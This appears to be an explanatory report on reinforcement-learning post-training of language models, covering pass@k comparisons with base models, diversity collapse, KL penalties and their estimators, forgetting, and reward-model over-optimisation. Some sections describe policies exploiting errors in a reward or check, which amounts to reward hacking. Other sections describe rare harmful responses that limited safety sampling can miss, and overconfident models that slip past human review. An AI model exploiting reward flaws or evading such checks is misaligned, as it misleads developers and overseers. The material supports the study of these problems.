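The trained model is far better for a user who asks once. The base model does better with 18 or more attempts, but this helps only if something, such as a test suite, can pick out the correct attempt.

Running exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore sample a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one correct one:

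1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

### Base models ahead at many attempts

The dispute over what training adds began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and other tests covered programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

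The researchers also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows scores on competition problems similar to those in training (Omni-MATH) and on a separate benchmark (MATH500).

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
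| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, Omni-MATH accuracy rose by only 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4. The loss was therefore small and came mainly from long training. Six algorithms tested on the same Omni-MATH problems ended with a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three matched or slightly beat the base model.

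To see whether training enabled the model to solve new problems, Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

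The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one, raised scores regardless of the number of attempts. Lower entropy explained only part of the narrowing. The researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts.

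### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely to happen at least once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with enough attempts. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and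 free-form answers unlike those in training.

A reward for the final answer can improve reasoning without checking it. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning reaches it 30% of the time, and the model produces each equally often. The mean reward is 0.6, so the average advantage is +0.3 for sound reasoning and −0.3 for faulty reasoning. But a faulty attempt that reaches the right answer still gets an advantage of +0.4, so training makes it more likely. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still contained faulty reasoning.

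The guessing objection weakens Yue and colleagues' conclusion but does not overturn it. They found the same pattern in programming, where a program can rarely pass a full test suite by luck. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers but relied on a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning. They ran this model several times on each answer and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but its judgements could still be biased towards the tidier style of a trained model.

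### How training loses rare solutions

If each problem had its own logits, the average update would never reduce the chance of solving a problem, because correct answers have above-average rewards. When training does reduce that chance, the cause must be randomness in sampling or parameters that different problems share.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses the second cause using a policy that chooses among a fixed set of strategies. Suppose strategy X solves 60% of problems, strategy Y solves the other 40%, and the policy picks each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes the policy pick X 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 59.8% but pass@10 falls to 63.8%, because the policy almost never tries Y.

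Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because Liu's model uses the same mixture of strategies for every problem, whereas a language model can learn which strategy suits which problem. The strategies in Liu's model are also fixed, so the theorem doesn't show whether training creates new ones.

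In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) link the losses to updates on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8 and the estimated pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further updates on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256 but keep concentrating the policy on the answers it favours.

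Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of about 7,500 problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This net fall included some gains, because the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successful rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

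One proposed method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model solves often. On AIME 2025, it solved 63.3% of problems within 256 attempts (pass@256), compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for GRPO, though the ten-point gain over the base model is only three problems. On OlympiadBench, it matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5%, but keeping rare solutions meant a lower pass@1 than GRPO's (37.1% compared with 39.6%).

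Problems where repeated attempts help most are also the most at risk from narrowing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts matter when the right answer is rare, but add little when the model's most likely answer is already right. Losing rare right answers therefore makes a model less useful for searching through many possible solutions, even if its accuracy improves.

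### Whether training creates new abilities

A model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking, no answer is new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) focuses instead on what a model can practically produce with limited sampling and training. By this standard, a model gains a new ability when training raises a solution's frequency from one in a billion attempts to one in ten, even though the solution was already possible.

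Such increases are plausible when a solution has many steps. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it solves the problem about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates complex solutions this way, by improving steps the model can learn on simpler tasks.

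In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes between whether a base model can carry out each step alone and whether it ever samples a complete solution. In experiments with three small models on synthetic tasks, some models that performed every step reliably still failed to improve, because they never sampled a complete solution during training and so never earned a reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, reinforcement learning led to large gains.

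Rewards for partial progress can also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that produced the desired solution about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only the complete solution earned a reward, but with more frequent rewards along the way, the model's success rate reached nearly 50%.

Longer training may also produce new ways of reasoning. In 2025, the ProRL project reported behaviour that the base model did not show even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. The ProRL researchers suggested that earlier experiments had stopped too early and covered too few subjects. But Wen and colleagues note that the project also found a drop in pass@k, so a model can gain some ways of reasoning while losing others.

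Agents can benefit from information they find during a task. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest questions required the agent to use the result of one search to write the next. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of interaction per attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. A model trained instead to imitate expert demonstrations for the same training questions solved 73.

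Training added only five questions to those the agent could answer and removed one, though the researchers describe this as a real expansion of what the agent can do. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The researchers also found that training mainly favoured strategies the model already had, especially better ways of using the information it retrieved.

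By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They can't have copied those solutions from pre-training text, so AI systems in general are clearly not limited to what a small base model finds in 256 attempts. But these systems also have stronger base models, tools and far more computation, so their success doesn't show how much policy-gradient training contributed. The controlled studies are consistent with the view that training makes existing steps and strategies more likely, which can produce solutions that were previously out of practical reach. This works only if the model earns some reward during training, and it can make other solutions rarer.

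### Less variety after preference training

Researchers noticed a loss of variety in preference-trained models before reasoning models became common. Chen and colleagues trace the observation to Kirk and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that RLHF reduced the diversity of a model's outputs. Variety is useful in mathematics mainly as a way to find the right answer, but it is often part of what people want from advice, fiction or political discussion.

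A reward based on average approval favours the majority's answer even when the minority is large. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer X to a question about values and 40% prefer Y, and each annotator approves only of the preferred answer. A policy that gives X 60% of the time and Y 40% gets an average approval of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A policy that always gives X gets 60%. Training therefore pushes the probability of Y towards zero unless something else, such as a KL penalty, counteracts it. A developer who wants a model to represent both views has to reward that directly, for example by scoring a set of answers together or rewarding answers that describe the disagreement.

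More recently, Jin and colleagues found that the diversity of a model's answers closely followed its entropy during training. Entropy also fell on prompts outside the training subject, though less than on prompts within it, so training on mathematics may make answers to other questions somewhat more uniform too. Across the saved versions of their models, higher entropy tended to go with better pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.59. The correlations between entropy and average accuracy were mostly close to zero.

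### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. *Miscalibration* is a mismatch between the two, and overconfidence is the kind that most concerns people who rely on a model's answers.

Rewards for correct answers can cause overconfidence by the same arithmetic as in the approval example. Suppose the available evidence on a certain kind of yes-or-no question points to yes, and yes is right 60% of the time. A model that says yes with 60% probability is well calibrated but earns an average reward of 0.52. A model that always says yes earns 0.60, but its probabilities no longer show that it will be wrong 40% of the time.

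Jin and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. Before training, the model generally gave higher probability to its correct answers. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them, so probability became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

The researchers then varied the entropy bonus to see whether miscalibration changed with entropy. A negative bonus, which speeds up entropy collapse, made the overconfidence worse. A small positive bonus reduced it, and a larger one reduced it further. This is better evidence than a correlation because they varied the bonus themselves. But they tested only one mathematics model and did not ask it to state its confidence in words. A model's token probabilities can be too high while its stated confidence is reasonable, or the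 other way round.

Miscalibration makes human oversight harder. A developer might send an answer to a human reviewer when the model gives it a low probability, or when ten sampled answers disagree. If the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, neither test sends it to the reviewer. Agreement between samples is useful evidence only if the model's answers still vary on questions it is likely to get wrong.

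### Rare behaviour that sampling can miss

Narrowing can also hide unwanted behaviour without removing it. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, and as Qu notes, it's impossible to tell an impossible answer from a very unlikely one with a limited number of samples. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts.

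In safety tests, a tester needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, where p is the behaviour's probability. For a harmful response that occurs once in 1,000 answers, this is about 3,000 samples. If training makes the response 1,000 times rarer, the number rises to about 3 million. The lower rate is an improvement for users, but a model that gives 10 million answers would still produce the harmful response ten times on average.

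Tests usually use a limited set of prompts, and a response that is very rare on those prompts may be common on others. Later training can also bring it back if it earns a high reward. Developers who want to know whether a model could produce a behaviour can therefore also test the version from before reward training, sample many times, and try fine-tuning the model to bring the behaviour out. If the behaviour doesn't appear in a few samples from the final model, that shows only that it is uncommon under the test's conditions.

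## What the KL penalty does to the final distribution

When training maximizes expected reward alone, the best possible policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if the original model almost never gave it. To prevent this, developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, called the reference model. The best possible policy then balances earning high rewards against staying close to the reference model's probabilities.

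### The objective and its optimum

Let q(a) be the reference model's probability of answer a, and p(a) the trained policy's. The penalized objective is

Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by exp(r(a)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

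p\*(a) = q(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(p\*(a)/q(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels q(a) and leaves

β ln Z − β Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p\*(a))

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of p from p\*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. So the objective is highest when p equals p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

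The table shows the optimum for the example with an acceptable answer A, a poor answer B and an excellent answer C.

| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.478 | 0 |
| 1 | 91.5% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0.488 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 86.4% | 1.9% | 11.7% | 0.553 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 37.7% | 0.2% | 62.1% | 0.810 | 2.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 0.0001% | 99.6% | 0.998 | 4.56 |
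| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.000 | 4.61 |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy scores 0.810 − 0.1 × 2.23 = 0.587. The reference model scores 0.478, and a policy that always gives C scores only 0.539 because it diverges more from the reference model.

C overtakes A when β falls to 0.5/ln 90, or about 0.11. Around this value, small changes in β change the final distribution a lot, so a good setting is hard to guess in advance. One solution is to choose a target divergence and adjust β to reach it. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RLHF to language models did this, raising β when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% at a time.

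The penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a reward for answers that are likely under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability, provided the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But that probability can be tiny. At β = 0.05, B appears about once in a million answers.

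*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to maximizing expected reward. The penalty counteracts the collapse but doesn't remove this cause. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example, A would get 29%, B 12% and C 59%. No answer disappears, but B, the poor answer, becomes more common than it was before training.

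### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility predicts the evidence, then rescales the results. The penalized optimum has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(r(a)/β) as the evidence.

Suppose the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The reference model writes two texts equally often, one with a 90% chance of being inoffensive and the other with a 10% chance. The optimal policy writes the first text nine times as often as the second. Bayes' rule gives the same odds that the reference model wrote the first text rather than the second, given that it wrote one of them and the text was inoffensive. Halving β raises the odds to 81 to 1,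 which is like updating on the same evidence twice.

On this view, training can fail in two ways. The target distribution may be wrong, for example because the reward is flawed, or training may not reach the target. Korbak and colleagues classify collapse under unpenalized training as the first kind, because even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, the optimal policy would repeat its best answer.

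They also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the penalty rather than reward maximization. They point out that training without the penalty had made text less fluent and varied in many tasks, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning worked well. The argument is less convincing for mathematics, where unpenalized training has since worked well and a narrow policy does little harm if its answers are right.

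Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view is little help in choosing β. It also did not explain an earlier finding that reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when student models were trained to match a teacher's token probabilities on the students' own rollouts. In all 25 teacher–student pairs, accuracy at first rose almost linearly with the square root of the divergence.

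Their explanation is that a small change in the parameters changes accuracy in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Doubling an early gain in accuracy therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. This explanation covers only the start of training, and the later results in these experiments were irregular.

### Stopping before the optimum

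The Bayesian reading describes the policy that penalized training would reach if it converged, but real runs often stop earlier. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, where the divergence is at its minimum, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the first update is the same as without it. Under the plain gradient, C, the best answer, therefore becomes rarer at first. The penalized optimum never makes the best answer rarer than it is in the reference model, so the policy at this stage doesn't match the optimum for any value of β.

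With the natural gradient and no KL penalty, the replicator equation gives probabilities proportional to q(a) exp(r(a)t) after time t. This is the penalized optimum for β = 1/t, so stopping after 10 units of time gives the same policy as training to convergence with β = 0.1.

This helps explain why, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. The two methods match exactly only for average natural-gradient updates with separate logits.

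Replacing the reference model during training weakens the penalty. If each round of training reaches the optimum and its result becomes the reference model for the next, two rounds at β = 0.2 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines such replacements with a corrected KL calculation and a new form of clipping. The method beat DAPO by up to six percentage points on the AIME problems, but its penalty no longer measures distance from the original model.

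### Answers with equal rewards

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p\*(a)/p\*(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to study how varied the optimum is. If two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. If A and C both earned a reward of 1.0, for example, A would remain 90 times as common as C at every β. Verifiable rewards usually create this situation, because all correct answers earn the same score.

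A small β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 10⁴³. They conclude that the policy that maximizes the objective is often narrow, so unlimited computation and perfect optimization would not prevent the narrowing.

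Keeping the old ratio can still preserve more variety than training without the penalty. In the earlier example of methods X and Y, the plain gradient raised X's share of successes from 60% to 92%. At the penalized optimum, it would return to 60%. But with β = 0.001 and X's share at 92%, the penalty gives Y an advantage over X equal to only 0.002 in reward, so the correction could take a very long time.

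GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The optimum can't explain the runs that ended with only 2, because 1 is still more common at the optimum. Chance in sampling probably caused those runs, amplified by the plain gradient's tendency to favour whichever answer is already more likely.

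Their remedy, *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA), raises the rewards of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. It picks the good answer that the reference model considers most likely as an anchor, then gives every good answer a the reward

anchor's reward + β × ln(q(anchor)/q(a))

If A and C both earned 1.0 and β were 0.1, MARA would raise C's reward to 1.45, and A and C would be equally likely at the optimum. In the number experiment, many runs with MARA produced 1 and 2 almost equally often.

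In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on users' requests with a reward model and tested on creative questions. MARA scored 1.45 on a second reward model, compared with 1.28 for RLOO and 1.32 for GRPO. It improved most measures of variety, but the answers' meanings were still less varied than before training. MARA is also risky when the reward is flawed, because a rare answer that scores well by exploiting the flaw gets the same bonus as a rare good answer.

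*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the standard KL penalty that might preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues found that equally rewarded answers keep their old probability ratio even when the two distributions in the divergence are reversed, so reversing them isn't enough to preserve variety.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Calculating the exact divergence would require a sum over every possible answer, so training programs estimate it from sampled tokens. If p and q are the trained policy's and the reference model's probabilities of a sampled token, the two most common estimates are

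K1 = ln(p/q)

K3 = q/p − 1 − ln(q/p)

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and training raises the first token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5 and lowers the second's from 0.75 to 0.5. The K1 estimate of the KL divergence is 0.69 when the model samples the first token and −0.41 when it samples the second. The K3 estimates are 0.19 and 0.09. Both estimators average 0.14, the true divergence, but K3 varies less between samples.

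RLHF with PPO usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the *loss*, the quantity that the program differentiates and minimizes. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that adding the estimate to the loss generally gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples that token, but differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect.

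With K1 in the loss, the resulting gradient averages zero, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. The supposed penalty only adds noise. With K3, the result for a single choice is the gradient of the reversed divergence, which averages over the reference model's probabilities instead of the policy's. This penalty has a different optimum:

β q(a)/(Λ − r(a))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.1, the three-answer example gives A 18%, B 1.1% and C 81%, compared with 38%, 0.2% and 62% under the intended penalty.

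Penalizing each token separately in the loss causes another error, because it ignores how one token affects later ones. Suppose an opening word leads into passages that the reference model would rarely write. The loss pushes against the unusual tokens in those passages, but not against the opening word.

The errors matter little while the policy stays close to the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, putting K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient for K1 gave similar rewards at the same divergence. They then trained a model of the same size to match a 70-billion-parameter model, with a much larger divergence at the start. Putting K3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence, while the correct gradients did reduce it, fastest when they included effects on later tokens.

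*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared the options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with fully on-policy updates.

| Estimate | Where it goes | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
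| K3 | Loss | Reversed divergence at each token | Stable |

Putting K3 in the reward can drive the policy away from the reference model. Suppose a token's probability is 0.5 under the reference model but has fallen to 0.01 under the policy. When the policy samples that token, K1 gives it a bonus of 3.9β, which helps raise its probability again, whereas K3 gives it a penalty of 45β, which lowers its probability further.

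Using the K1 estimator in the reward also led to better scores than using the K3 estimator in the loss. At β = 0.05, the relative improvement for the Qwen model averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The details of the KL calculation can therefore affect performance well outside the training subject.

### Why many runs drop the penalty

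In RLHF, the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards answers that exploit the reward model's errors. An automatic check of a mathematical answer leaves fewer errors to exploit, so the penalty offers less protection there. The penalty also limits useful changes. Shah and colleagues found that a weaker penalty (lower β) gave higher accuracy under both stable options, and Cui and colleagues also found that a KL penalty reduced accuracy.

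The KL penalty grows with the length of the answer because the divergence adds up over its tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 100 over 10,000 tokens. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. The reference model must also process every rollout, which takes extra memory and computation.

For short answers, such a small β barely limits final accuracy. If the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy solves it at least half the time whenever β is below about 0.109. At β = 0.001, success is almost certain, as it is without a penalty.

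The penalty can still be useful when training is not on-policy. Large training systems often generate new rollouts while the policy is updating, so the rollouts come from older versions of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a small one (β = 0.005) kept it stable when they used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

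### An entropy bonus in place of the penalty

Unlike the KL penalty, an entropy bonus needs no reference model. With a bonus of weight α, the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r(a)/α), the same as under a KL penalty of weight α with a reference model that assigns every possible text equal probability. Suppose the three-answer example also included a trillion nonsensical answers with a reward of 0. At α = 0.1, exp(r(a)/α) would be 1 for each of them and about 22,000 for C, so almost all the probability would go to nonsense. The KL penalty avoids this because a good reference model assigns nonsense very little probability.

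Çağatan and Akgün (*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, 2025) compared the KL penalty with an entropy bonus on a summarization task, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They put both terms in the reward and divided the entropy term by the answer's length, so that longer answers would not automatically get a larger bonus. Another language model judged the models' summaries against reference summaries.

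At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training with the KL penalty worked well, but the entropy bonus led to over-optimization in all three models. Reducing the rate to 10⁻⁷ made training stable for the smallest and largest models. But the smallest did equally well with no bonus, so its stability came from the lower rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point with any bonus tested, even at half the lower rate.

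Çağatan and Akgün explain that the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model and pulls it back. An entropy bonus does not pull the policy back, because it rewards unlikely answers however far the policy has moved. In runs with the bonus, the divergence between successive versions of the policy kept increasing. Tightening PPO's clipping limit to as little as 0.0001 did not solve the problem for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

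They also reversed the sign of the bonus to reward low entropy. This prevented over-optimization in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, which suggests that the bonus had contributed to the problem. The reversal did not help the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They ran each setting only once, on one task, so the irregular pattern across model sizes could be due to chance.

### Staying close without a penalty

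On-policy training tends to keep a model close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO without a penalty to supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. GRPO left performance on unrelated tests almost unchanged as the models learned. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting.

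A model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in experiments with language models. These figures use the reversed divergence, which averages over the starting model's probabilities. In the image experiment, the ordinary divergence explained 93%, while measures of how much the parameters had changed explained at most 58%.

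Shenfeld and colleagues tested two other methods on the science questions to find out why GRPO moved the model less. Rejection sampling from the model itself behaved like GRPO, although it didn't penalize bad answers. Training on both good and bad answers from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training also penalized bad ones.

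The example of methods X and Y shows that a policy can become perfectly accurate while staying close to the original model. The model initially succeeds 10% of the time, and the smallest change that makes it always succeed keeps X and Y in their original proportions, giving a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that all use Y, which the model initially uses in 4% of attempts, would give a divergence of ln 25 ≈ 3.22. Demonstrations of a method the model almost never uses would give a much larger divergence.

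Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model. This holds for the natural gradient but only approximately for the plain gradient. If X's share rises to 92%, the divergence is about 2.57, still well below the divergence from fine-tuning on Y alone.

Supervised fine-tuning can also keep a model close to its original distribution if the examples are well chosen. In the image experiment, training on the correct labels calculated to require the least divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's results. Developers could therefore reduce forgetting by choosing demonstrations to which the model already assigns fairly high probability.

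Policy-gradient training causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but models can still lose earlier skills. *The Choice of Divergence* describes this loss as a frequent problem in training with verifiable rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the largest models, and they say it is still unknown why divergence on a new task disrupts old skills.

A small average divergence can also hide an important change. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful response from 1% to 50% on one prompt in 1,000 and leaves the other prompts alone. The divergence on that prompt is 1.61, but the average over all prompts is only 0.0016.

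## How training exploits errors in the reward

If the reward overrates some answers, policy-gradient training makes those answers more common, along with the good ones. With a reward model, the true reward usually rises for a while before it falls. With an automatic check, an exploit can stay rare for most of a run and then quickly become dominant.

### A reward model in place of people

Over-optimisation is expensive to study because researchers need human judgements of the answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward.

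The gold model had 6 billion parameters and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or *best-of-n sampling*, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples.

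With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation against the proxy continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

policy gradient: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The policy-gradient formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

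Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). For the policy gradient, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b exp(a/b − 1). The table uses invented constants to show the curves' shapes.

| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.25) | Policy gradient (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
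| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 20 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is back to zero | 16 | 148 |

Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods have optimised. The two methods' gold scores were more similar at equal proxy scores, and PPO's peak was slightly higher.

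Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger divergence. In the policy-gradient example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak gain from 1.8 to 3.1. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

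Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not raise the gold score. The penalty had an effect like stopping the run early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment covers only one source of error, the difference between the proxy and the labels it learned from. Human labels can also differ from what people want, for example when annotators prefer an answer that only looks correct.

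### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. An answer that scores s above average is then better than average by

s × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, one point better in truth. Optimisation therefore produces half the improvement measured by the proxy, but it never makes answers worse on average.

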